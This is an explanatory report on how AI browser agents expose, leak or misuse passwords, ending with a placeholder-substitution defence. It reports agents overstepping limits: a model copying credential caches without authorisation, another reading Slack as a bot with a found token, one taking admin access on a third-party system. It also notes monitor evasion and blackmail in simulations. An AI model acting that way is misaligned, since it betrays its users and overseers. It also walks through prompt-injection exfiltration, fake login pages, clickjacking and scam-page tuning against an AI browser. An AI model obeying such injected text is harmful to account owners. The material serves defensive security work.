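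Both companies offer zero data retention, which means they don't store prompts or responses after returning a result, but each makes exceptions. Anthropic may still keep conversations that its safety systems flag. It also requires 30-day retention for its Mythos and Fable models unless it grants an exemption. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, so the company has to keep those requests long enough to compare them.

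Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports on a system that lets OpenAI run automated safety checks for eligible enterprise and API customers while preserving zero retention. It doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. An agreement with a model provider also doesn't remove the password from the developer's own logs.

### Staff access and training

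Anthropic states that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations with Mythos and Fable models that it has to retain. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access for reasons such as a safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. OpenAI reserves the right to retain and review flagged content from some customers who would otherwise have zero retention, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. An ordinary login shouldn't trigger a flag, but one would be more likely if an injected instruction made the agent attempt something harmful. The transcript that reviewers then read would include the password.

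Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on API data by default, a rule OpenAI has followed since 1 March 2023. The exceptions require the customer to act, but a customer can easily do so without thinking about passwords. Anthropic may train on material that a customer explicitly reports to it, and it keeps data associated with feedback for five years. A developer whose agent keeps failing to log in has a good reason to file a bug report and would naturally attach a transcript of the failed login, which may contain the password.

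On personal ChatGPT plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting determines whether OpenAI may train on the user's conversations. Xcelcor reports that the setting also covers the actions a dot takes and data from connected apps. The user's data-control settings apply to anything that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, reads on websites through the cloud browser.

OpenAI doesn't store a username and password that a user enters in the sign-in form of ChatGPT's cloud browser. But a password pasted into the chat stays in the history until the user deletes the chat. Owners of Enterprise workspaces can set a retention limit of 90 days or more. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

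A password in an uploaded document is kept for as long as the file is. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files in a project remain until someone deletes the file or the project, or a workspace policy removes them. OpenAI then schedules the data for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it longer.

Older guides may mention a 90-day rule from *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn. Under that rule, OpenAI had up to 90 days to erase chats and screenshots after the user deleted them. According to the page, authorised staff and service providers could also see content, including screenshots, for purposes such as investigating abuse, providing support or, unless the user had opted out, improving models. These rules don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT Work or dots. Users' histories may still contain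 old agent conversations, including any passwords pasted into them.

### Documented leaks and possible ones

Chen and colleagues found forgotten debugging messages in agent skills. These messages can also put credentials in any log that captures the program's output. They tested with fake credentials, so their results show that published software has this flaw, but not how often anyone has exploited it.

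AWS warns of possible leaks through screenshots and OpenAI of possible leaks through cache probing, but neither warning includes an actual case. Someone could also, in principle, recover a password from a trained model, because language models memorise some strings in their training data, especially those that occur many times. But the transcript containing the password would first have to be eligible for training and pass any filtering. The model would then have to memorise the password, and someone would have to find a prompt that makes the model output it, all before the owner changes the password.

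A searchable log is a more immediate danger because it may hold the exact password within seconds of the login, next to the site's address and the username. Anyone who can open the log can read all three. Deleting it wouldn't remove the copies held by the model provider or a monitoring service, but changing the password makes every copy useless for signing in.

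## How attackers obtain the password or have it typed in the wrong place

An attacker without access to the logs can still get a password from an agent in two ways. The first is theft from the context, where text on a web page or in an email makes the model send out a password it has read. The second is misdirected typing, where the user asks the agent to sign in and the agent types the password into a page or window the attacker controls. The two need different defences, because a model that ignores every injected instruction may still type the password into a convincing fake.

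### Theft from the context

After signing in to the portal, the agent might open an invoice whose notes field contains a stranger's instruction to send the login details elsewhere. The password is still in the context, so a model that mistakes the instruction for part of its task can leak it by writing `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` again in a call that the harness would process like any other.

This theft requires a secret in the context, some untrusted content and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison, whose *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) is part of a series on prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The three together are enough because the attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the model to send out the secret. The attacker needs no flaw in the browser and no access to the bookkeeper's computer.

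A computer-use agent can't easily avoid untrusted content, because its job involves reading other people's pages. It also can't easily be kept from sending data out, because the clicks and keystrokes it needs for its work can also post a comment or submit a form. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats the trustworthiness of an agent's input, the sensitivity of the data it can reach and the actions it can take as separate design choices. A developer can therefore restrict one without restricting the others. For an agent that has to browse, removing the password is usually easier than restricting the pages it reads or the actions it takes.

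A password can leak through a web address as well as through a form or message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a site the full address it requests, and sites commonly log these addresses. If the model adds a password to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the attacker receives it as soon as the browser makes the request. The request may be for an embedded image or a link preview, so the user may see nothing unusual in the chat.

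*EIA* (2024), short for Environmental Injection Attack, describes an early experiment with two ways of planting a form field that collects private information from a web agent. One was to add a new form containing an instruction, and the other was to copy an element already on the page, changing only attributes a person wouldn't see. The form submitted itself and then disappeared, so the agent could continue its task normally. The attack targeted private information in general, not passwords specifically.

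### How often injected instructions succeed

*EIA* assumes that the attacker can change the page's code, which few attackers can do on a site they don't own. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to text in places where any user can write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. It connects a virtual Ubuntu desktop to copies of three websites, partly to isolate the browser from the live web, which OS-Harm, an earlier test suite for desktop agents, doesn't do. The agents had ordinary jobs, such as installing software with the help of a forum post, and the attacker's text was disguised as part of the help they were using. The tests paired each of 9 jobs with each of 24 attacker goals and used 4 versions of each pair, for a total of 864 cases.

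When each agent started on the page with the malicious text, OpenAI's Operator carried out the attacker's goal in 7.6% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9%. The highest rate was 66.2%. Agents attempted the attacker's goal far more often than they completed it, in up to 92.5% of cases, so some attacks failed only because the agent wasn't able to finish them. When agents had to find their own way to the page, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 completed the attack 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 50% of the time.

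In these tests, the attack closest to password theft was getting the agent to send a local file to the attacker through a chat, an upload or a public post. A password in the model's context would probably be easier to steal, since the model could write it out without finding or opening anything.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report much lower rates from a public competition. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 8 of which involved computer use. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final answer to the user. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition did not focus on credentials, and the harms ranged from marking an urgent email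 as read to inserting a backdoor into a program.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives a third figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in the company's browser extension. About 1% of attacks succeeded when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. This test also covered prompt injection generally.

The same model scores 0.5%, 1% and 83% mostly because the tests differ. The competition counts every failed draft as an attempt and requires an attack to be concealed as well as harmful. Anthropic tested its model together with the product's safeguards. Liao and colleagues deliberately chose high-risk conditions, in which the agent is looking for instructions and the attacker supplies some. An invoice note with an instruction to send a password elsewhere fits the agent's task less closely than a false installation step does, so its success rate is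 probably lower than 83%, but none of these experiments measured it.

### Falling rates and repeated attempts

Model companies defend against injected instructions mainly through training and automated detection. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for refusing to comply. Anthropic's classifiers also look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes similar training and a set of automated monitors, which OpenAI can update quickly when it discovers a new attack.

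These efforts have had some effect. Anthropic reports a large improvement since the first preview of its extension, although the 1% figure doesn't show how much the classifiers contribute because it covers the model and its safeguards together. The end-to-end rate Liao and colleagues measured fell by a third or more between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But none of the four additional defences they tried, some designed specifically for prompt injection, protected the agents adequately. Anthropic calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

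Willison objects that in security "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that resists one version of an attack may resist all similar versions. Still, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

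An attacker can try many victims instead of retrying on one. An injected comment on a popular page may reach thousands of agents, and at a success rate of 0.5% it would work against about 5 in every 1,000. Attackers could also refine a scam page in private and release only the finished version. In *AgenticBlabbering*, the security company Guardio intercepted the running commentary of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and used it to revise a scam page automatically until Comet stopped flagging it, which took less than four minutes.

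The best reply to this objection is that the model company sees attacks on all its users and can block a new one soon after it appears. Willison likes this approach but points out that it comes too late for the first victims. They are worse off if the attacker gets a password, because it may keep working until the owner changes it.

It is less clear how many attackers are trying. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, though it expected them to put considerable time and money into it. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had already said that attackers might try to extract credentials, among other things.

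### Keystrokes carry no check of the site

Misdirected typing needs no injected instruction. It exploits a difference between typing a password and having a password manager fill it in.

A password manager stores each password with the web address it belongs to. Before it offers to fill a login form, it compares that address with the address of the page. It won't offer to fill the password on a copy of the supplier's portal at a slightly different address, however good the copy looks. People who are used to having their passwords filled in may notice that the offer is missing and stop.

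Neither the `type` call nor the resulting keystrokes specify which site the password is for, so the password goes to whatever has focus, whether that is a search box, a chat window or an attacker's login form.

That leaves the model to decide whether it is on the right site, but screenshots taken through browser-automation software usually leave out the address bar. Even if the harness supplies the address separately, the model has to know the correct one and think to compare them. A person typing a password from memory can be phished in the same way. But many people now have a password manager that compares the addresses for them, and an agent that types the password loses that protection.

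### Fake login pages

The best-known demonstration is a single case from 2025, in which Guardio's *Scamlexity* tested Comet in several scenarios. In one, the researchers sent a fake Wells Fargo email from a ProtonMail address, and Comet followed its link to a real phishing page imitating the bank without a warning.

Press accounts differ on what came next. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet entered a bank username and password. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* also reports that it filled in the credentials automatically. But CTech reports that Comet suggested the user enter the login details and helped to complete the form. If CTech is right, the agent's main failure was encouraging the user to trust the page, rather than leaking the password itself. Either way, one case can't show how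 often the attack succeeds.

An attacker can also create a reason to log in. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented login as necessary to continue and had a button leading to a fake login form. The 1,175 tasks were ordinary ones, such as finding or comparing information on the page, and the attack text was written without knowing which task the agent had.

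The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 using the Browser Use library. On average, the agents followed the false login link in 93% of tasks and entered private details in 86%. In a further test that allowed each page up to nine attempts, every page succeeded at least once with every model. The attack's success rate also depended on the software around the model, ranging from 68% to 89% when GPT-4o ran in three different agent frameworks.

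The details were synthetic "sensitive information" supplied with the task, so the 86% isn't a rate for passwords alone. All four companies have since released newer models. The result still matters for anyone who puts a password in the prompt, because the agent could leak it on an unrelated page before reaching the portal.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how seven models handle credentials, using synthetic accounts at 15 invented services, from banks to shops. In the main test, the user supplied an address and asked the agent to sign in. Half of the 512 cases were genuine, and the rest were unsafe in one of eight ways, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or a certificate warning. The models used a structured "submit login" call instead of keystrokes, but they still had to decide where to send the password, and they always had the address.

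All seven models leaked credentials. The rates in the unsafe cases ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 31.2%. After a successful fake login, agents typically also entered identity and financial details on a "verification" page.

One of the eight variants uses the correct address over plain HTTP rather than a fake site. The connection is unencrypted, so someone on the network could read the password. Opus 4.8 signed in in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled domains. Without the HTTP cases, the average sign-in rate falls to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8.

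The researchers also gave the agents different standing instructions. The table shows how often each model leaked account details in the unsafe cases.

| Model | No added guidance | Told to compare the page with the official domain | Given a tool that compares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
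| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% |

The comparison gives the agent the correct address and a rule to check it, which is roughly what a password manager has. General advice to act safely helped much less, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often with it (53.6%). With the comparison, the two Claude models still leaked in about one in eight cases, which matches the share of cases that use plain HTTP. The HTTP cases pass a comparison of domain names, so a rule that also required encryption might prevent most of the remaining leaks.

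Checking the domain didn't stop most models from logging in to genuine sites. Opus 4.8 failed to complete 18.8% of genuine logins without guidance but completed them all with the domain comparison. A cautiously worded request from the user cut GPT-5-mini's leaks from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the model then failed to complete 46.9% of genuine logins, up from none with a neutral request.

In a separate test, the agents had to sort an inbox and were not asked to sign in to anything. Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases but also ignored or declined 88.3% of genuine requests, so a low leak rate can simply mean that an agent does very little.

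### Why another test found almost no leaks

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents were far more careful with credentials than with payments. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including false shops, investment schemes and login pages, and sent agents based on six models to do ordinary tasks there. Depending on the model, the scams deceived agents in between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs. Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instruction contained a password, a code or a recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it.

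GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in both studies. It leaked credentials in 49.9% of Ahmed and colleagues' unsafe logins, but ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites deceived it only 6% of the time. Visible warning signs probably explain the difference. Every ScamWorld site shows one, such as a suspicious claim or condition, before the agent can take the final step. Most CredLeakBench pages look right except for the address, and the user has told the agent to sign in there.

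Other ScamWorld results fit this explanation. Hiding the web address from the agents made little difference, and only 3.2% of the responses that flagged a scam relied on the address alone. The models seem to be good at spotting a suspicious-looking page but much worse at noticing when an ordinary-looking page is at the wrong address. Noticing the wrong address matters more for passwords, because a phishing page can be an exact copy of the real one.

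Wu and colleagues also tested a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams. It reduced deception by 24 percentage points and task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

### The gap between the screenshot and the keystroke

An agent can also choose the right box on the right site and still type the password somewhere else, because the screen may change while the model is deciding what to do. Security researchers call this gap between checking the screen and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

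In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A new window can appear in far less time. If the model sends a click, a password and the Enter key as one batch, all three depend on the same old screenshot, so a new window that receives the click would probably receive the password too.

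Xu tested this with clicks. A hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot, and it received all 45 of Opus 4.6's clicks. The same window received 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, but only because those models aimed slightly lower. An attacker who knew which model was in use could move the window to match its aim.

This attack requires a malicious program on the agent's computer, which limits its importance for passwords. On X11, the Linux display system in Xu's test, such a program can normally record keystrokes without manipulating windows.

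A hostile website needs less access. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a clickjacking attack in which the page changes after the agent has planned its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents against such changes on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. The same problem can occur without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot where the agent is about to click.

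Agents that click at screen coordinates were the most vulnerable to layout changes, because the same point may fall on a different button after the change. Agents that name an element often avoided this, because the action usually failed if the element was gone instead of landing on something else. For a login, this favours tools that fill a specified password box over the `type` call, which types into whatever has focus.

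Both studies measured misdirected actions, not stolen passwords. One of Jiang and colleagues' pages did involve a credential, a one-time code, but it expired while the agent was still processing, and the login failed. A theft would require focus to move to an attacker-controlled page or window just before the agent types.

The remedy is for the agent to check the screen again before acting. Xu's version compares the target area, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used overlaid or swapped windows, with no false alarms and a delay of less than 0.1 seconds. It missed nearly every attack that placed an invisible layer on a web page, because the earlier and later screenshots were identical.

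Jiang and colleagues' version runs inside the browser, where it can detect changes to the page's code as well as its layout. It cancels the action if anything relevant has changed, and shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. A developer could use both versions, but neither would help with a fake login page that doesn't change.

### Link checks and site allow lists

Some defences work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because ordinary software enforces them. For example, before an agent automatically opens an address, OpenAI's link check looks for that exact address in an index of public pages, which a crawler compiled without access to anyone's conversations. An address with the bookkeeper's password at the end would not be in the index. The agent must then try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the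 conversation.

The check covers only data that leaks through the URL. It doesn't stop a model from typing a password into a form on a well-known page or sending it in a message. It also relies on the user to take the warning seriously. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks the check prevents.

An allow list is simpler and, for a narrow task, stricter. AWS's *Nova Act SDK security* explains how developers can give Amazon's browser agent a list of permitted sites. Each time the agent observes the page, their code then checks the browser's address and stops the agent if the address isn't on the list. For the invoice task, the list might contain only the supplier's portal and its login service. The agent would then stop at a fake login page before typing anything, provided the page's address wasn't on the list.

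Because the check follows the observation, the browser may already have requested a forbidden page and sent any secret contained in its address. Blocking the request at the network level would close this gap. OpenAI notes that many trusted sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination. It also argues that strict lists produce so many warnings on the open web that people learn to click through them. This is a serious drawback for a general assistant, but much less so for an agent that visits one supplier every month.

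AWS gives no success rate for its allow list and warns that it can't guarantee its trained defences will block every injection. The list also doesn't protect against attacks within a permitted site. If another customer of the supplier can send messages through the portal, that customer could inject an instruction to put the password in a reply, and the agent could follow it without leaving the site.

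## What the model itself does with a password it holds

Site lists and link checks limit where an agent can go. Once the agent is on a permitted site with the password in its context, the password's safety depends on how the model behaves. Developers can influence that behaviour through written instructions, and model companies through training. Both reduce leaks, but neither has eliminated them in published tests.

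### OpenAI's rules for typing secrets

OpenAI's guidance for developers, as noted earlier, treats typing a password into a form as sending it to a third party. Opening a web address that contains one counts too. OpenAI also specifies how far the user must be involved in each kind of action. For credentials, the rules come to this:

| Action | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Log in to a site the user asked to visit | Go ahead if the original request explicitly allows it, and otherwise ask just before |
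| Type a password, code or API key into any other form | Ask just before, unless the user has approved that specific use |
| Change an API key or other lasting access to an account | Always ask just before |
| Change the computer's own password | Always ask just before |
| Complete the last step of changing a password | Hand over to the user |
| Get past a browser's HTTPS warning | Hand over to the user |

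The bookkeeper can therefore approve the portal login in the original request. "Download the November invoices" may not be explicit enough, since it doesn't mention signing in. If the agent has to ask, it must state what data it will send, who will receive it and why. The bookkeeper can then notice a wrong address, provided the model reports the address correctly.

Text on a web page or in a document the user pastes into the chat never counts as permission. A page's request to re-enter the password "for verification" doesn't by itself entitle the agent to type it.

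OpenAI doesn't explain why the user must complete a password change, but the likely reason is that a mistake could lock the user out of the account. The rule doesn't necessarily keep the new password from the model, because the agent may have typed it into the form before the user takes over for the last step. A user who wants to keep it secret from the model has to take over earlier.

OpenAI offers some of these rules as text to paste into an agent's instructions, but warns that instructions can't replace checks in the harness. An earlier version of the guide, OpenAI's *Computer use*, has the same confirmation levels without that warning. Harness checks are harder to write for passwords than for purchases. A `type` call alone doesn't show whether `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` is a password or a search term, so the harness would have to check which box has focus or compare the text with its own copy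 of the password.

The advice from Anthropic and AWS, covered earlier, is more about whether the model should have the password at all.

### What training adds

OpenAI also trains its models to follow rules like these. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, describes training on a company-wide policy for high-risk actions and on confirmation policies that developers can adapt. The confirmation policy is text in the system message, so it is in the same context as the password and the web pages, and it works only if the model gives it priority over them.

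OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much the policy helps. The tests use realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that invite mistakes. Every task can be completed safely. The table shows how often two of the models caused an unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
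|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sol to Astra helped more than adding the policy to Sol. The policy was much better at preventing transactions than data leaks, and it made no real difference to Astra's leak rate. This may be because a payment is an obvious point to stop and ask, while data can leak through a routine message or form.

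The 4.5% figure shows that a recent model with both training and written rules still leaks data under difficult conditions. It doesn't estimate how often Astra leaks passwords in normal use, because these tasks are deliberately difficult and OpenAI doesn't report passwords separately.

### An agent reserved for credentials

The login agent described earlier, which may answer only "Credential injected", comes from an experiment in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. The experiment compares a single agent with a team of a dispatcher, five specialists and a credential manager, the only team member that can read the saved logins. Both arrangements use the same task, tools and browser. The researchers tested four models under three conditions: ordinary instructions, stricter security instructions, and a mode in which agents plan before they act. They ran each combination of model, arrangement and condition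 12 times.

In the password test, the user asks the agent to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link leads to an Amazon login form at `ebuy.shop`. In the team version, the shopping specialist asks the credential manager to enter the Amazon login.

The fake site received the full username and password in 241 of 288 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each leaked them in at least 96% of runs. GPT-5.4 leaked them in 11% of runs when it worked alone, but in 69% when it worked as a team. A likely reason is that the team's credential manager receives another agent's summary of what is needed, but not the suspicious email that led to the site.

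The stricter instructions reduced leaks from 12 of 12 runs to 9 for the GPT-5.2 team, and from 11 to 7 for the GPT-5.4 team. They made almost no difference to the Claude models. Planning wasn't a dependable defence either. It reduced leaks for the GPT-5.4 team but raised the leak rate from zero to 33% when GPT-5.4 worked alone.

The wording of the stricter prompt may explain part of this. It forbids the credential manager to repeat a password and instructs the agent to check its full context and distrust text on the page, but it doesn't instruct the agent to compare the page's domain with the one saved with the login. On a reasonable reading, an agent could follow these instructions and still type the Amazon password into a convincing fake Amazon form. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, an explicit domain comparison prevented many more leaks than general advice did.

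In five runs, the agent remarked that the page's title and address didn't match, but in three of them it leaked the login anyway. After it found no saved login for `ebuy.shop`, it looked for an Amazon one and submitted that.

A separate test targeted session credentials. When a checkout failed, a forum post advised the agent to download its session data and upload the file to a "validation" site. The stricter instructions worked better here, probably because the attack violated them more obviously. Leaks fell to zero for Sonnet 4.6, both alone and in a team, and for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 working alone. The Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 teams still leaked in some runs, as did GPT-5.2 in both arrangements.

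Across all conditions, Sonnet 4.6 warned the user of an attack in 94% of these runs and leaked the session data in 32%. So it did both in at least a quarter of the runs, and a warning in the final answer doesn't stop an attacker from using a token they already have.

A separate credential manager reduces the number of times a model reads the password. Suppose it needs three requests, one to fetch the login, one to type it and one to report back. The model reads the fetched copy twice and the typed copy once, so it reads the password 3 times instead of the 110 in the earlier invoice example. But the password is still in a model's context, though a smaller one, and the model provider still receives it because the model has to write it out to fill the box. The credential manager can also read every other login saved in that browser profile.

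### Whether agents share only what a task needs

Data minimisation means using sensitive information only when a task requires it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested whether web agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude do this, and found that they tended to use private information unnecessarily. Additional instructions reduced the leaks. The study also found that watching agents complete whole tasks was a more realistic test than asking the models about privacy, so a model may mishandle a password even if it correctly answers a question about how to handle one.

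In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a form asks for something the user hasn't supplied but the agent could find elsewhere. In a product return, for example, the missing detail might be in the order history of the user's signed-in account. The form also suggests that extra information would help, but contains no hidden instructions.

The average disclosure score was about 37% across four kinds of task and three agent frameworks. The score reflects how many kinds of unnecessary information the agent submitted, how sensitive that information was and how much of it concerned other people. It isn't the percentage of runs with a leak.

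Telling the agents exactly which sources and fields they could use raised the share of runs that succeeded without unnecessary disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but the agents then completed only about 30% of tasks. On the medical form, these restrictions stopped all unnecessary disclosure, although the agents still opened sensitive records. Opening a record that contains a password is already a problem, because the password then enters the agent's context and any logs of it.

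A check just before submission worked better. A second model, GPT-5.5, compared the completed form with the material the user had provided and cleared any optional field whose contents went beyond that material. This reduced the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2% without lowering the task success rate.

In its current form, the check wouldn't protect a password. It never clears required fields, and the password box is normally required on a login page, even a fake one. The second model would also have to read the password to check it. Cheong and colleagues tested personal information such as contact and payment details, so their results are only indirect evidence about logins.

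### Credentials that nobody gave the model

A model may also find and use credentials on its own initiative. OpenAI recorded one such case while monitoring staff use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A remote job couldn't read its cloud files, so the model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked the model to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to find or move credentials.

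OpenAI reports a similar case for GPT-6 Astra. Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, the model looked through a running service's settings and found the secret token for the service's bot. It then used the token to read Slack messages as the bot. This happened in a simulation that replayed past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, with another model generating the tools' responses.

Serious misconduct was rare in that simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials.

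OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. If so, explicit prohibitions should help, and a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that they do. In the test, Astra had to solve difficult security exercises in a simulation that appeared to offer internet access. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

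An agent can also misuse credentials outside a simulation. SecurityWeek reports that during a faulty security test, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and used a password stored there to gain administrator access.

### Carelessness, eagerness and intent

A model that repeats a password in its reasoning or in a message is being careless. The data-minimisation studies suggest that such carelessness is common with private information, but they don't give a rate for passwords. In the token cases, by contrast, the model used each credential on purpose to finish an assigned task. The evidence for this over-eager use is direct, but it comes from a few published cases, mostly in software development.

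Deliberate misuse would mean using a credential for an aim of the model's own, or knowingly against its user. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it hasn't observed any by Sol or Astra. In an assessment that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it flagged actions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored, and that the model took those actions to finish the user's task. In a separate review of incidents during security tests, Anthropic calls Claude's actions misaligned but says the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout.

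The evidence of deliberate harm by models comes mainly from simulations. Anthropic found models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. These scenarios don't measure how often a model would misuse a password.

The lack of observed cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks.

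The model's motive may make little difference to the account's owner, since a bot token gives access to the same messages either way. It matters more when choosing a defence. Clear limits can correct an over-eager model that misjudges what its user would allow, but a model that intended to misuse a password could ignore them.

### What a rule can guarantee

Instructions and training make a leak less likely, but they can't rule one out. How much they help depends on the model, the wording and the attack, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another. Even if the model always obeyed, copies of the password would remain in the tool call and in any logs of it.

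If the model never receives the password, it can't repeat it, whatever instructions a web page contains. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it covers only that password, and only while the agent has no other way to reach it. Astra found the Slack token in a service's settings, not in its instructions, so a developer who keeps a password out of the prompt also has to keep it out of the files, settings and browser profiles that the agent can read.

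## Placeholders that the harness replaces with the real password

The most direct way to keep a typed password out of the context is to have the model type a placeholder, a harmless label such as `x_pass`, where the password should go. The harness holds the real password and swaps it in just before sending the keystrokes. The supplier's portal receives `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe`, but the model never reads or writes it.

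### The swap, step by step

The developer gives the harness a short list of labels, with the password for each and the sites that may receive it. The prompt contains only the label, for example "sign in with the password `x_pass`". The login then goes like this:

1. The model clicks the password box and writes a tool call containing `x_pass`.
2. The harness looks up the label. If the label isn't on the list, the harness returns an error, because otherwise it would type the six characters "x_pass" into the form.
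3. It asks the browser for the address of the page that will receive the keystrokes and compares it with the sites listed for that label. If they don't match, it types nothing.
4. It fetches the password from a file, an environment variable or an encrypted vault, and types it.
5. It returns a neutral result, such as "OK".
6. From then on, it searches the text it sends to the model and replaces any copy of the password with the label.

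Step 3 restores the check that a password manager makes and plain typing lacks. A convincing fake login page may lead the model to write `x_pass`, but the harness only compares addresses, so the page's appearance doesn't affect the check. Step 6 is necessary because the password can come back, for instance when a script reads the form or an error message repeats what the user entered.

The model's typing tool can stay the same because the harness replaces the placeholder after it receives the call. The method also works for one-time codes. With Browser Use, a developer can store the secret that an authenticator app uses to calculate its codes, and the library types the current six-digit code without revealing the secret.

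### The invoice login without the password

This is the earlier login again, with a label in the prompt and a harness that follows the six steps.

| Point in the task | What joins the context | Copies before | Copies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The instruction, the username and the label `x_pass` | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning | "I'll click the lower box and enter `x_pass`" | 2 | 0 |
| Type action | A `type` call with `x_pass` as its text | 3 | 0 |
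| Result of the type action | "OK" | 4 | 0 |
| Next screenshot | The password box, showing 18 dots | 4 | 0 |

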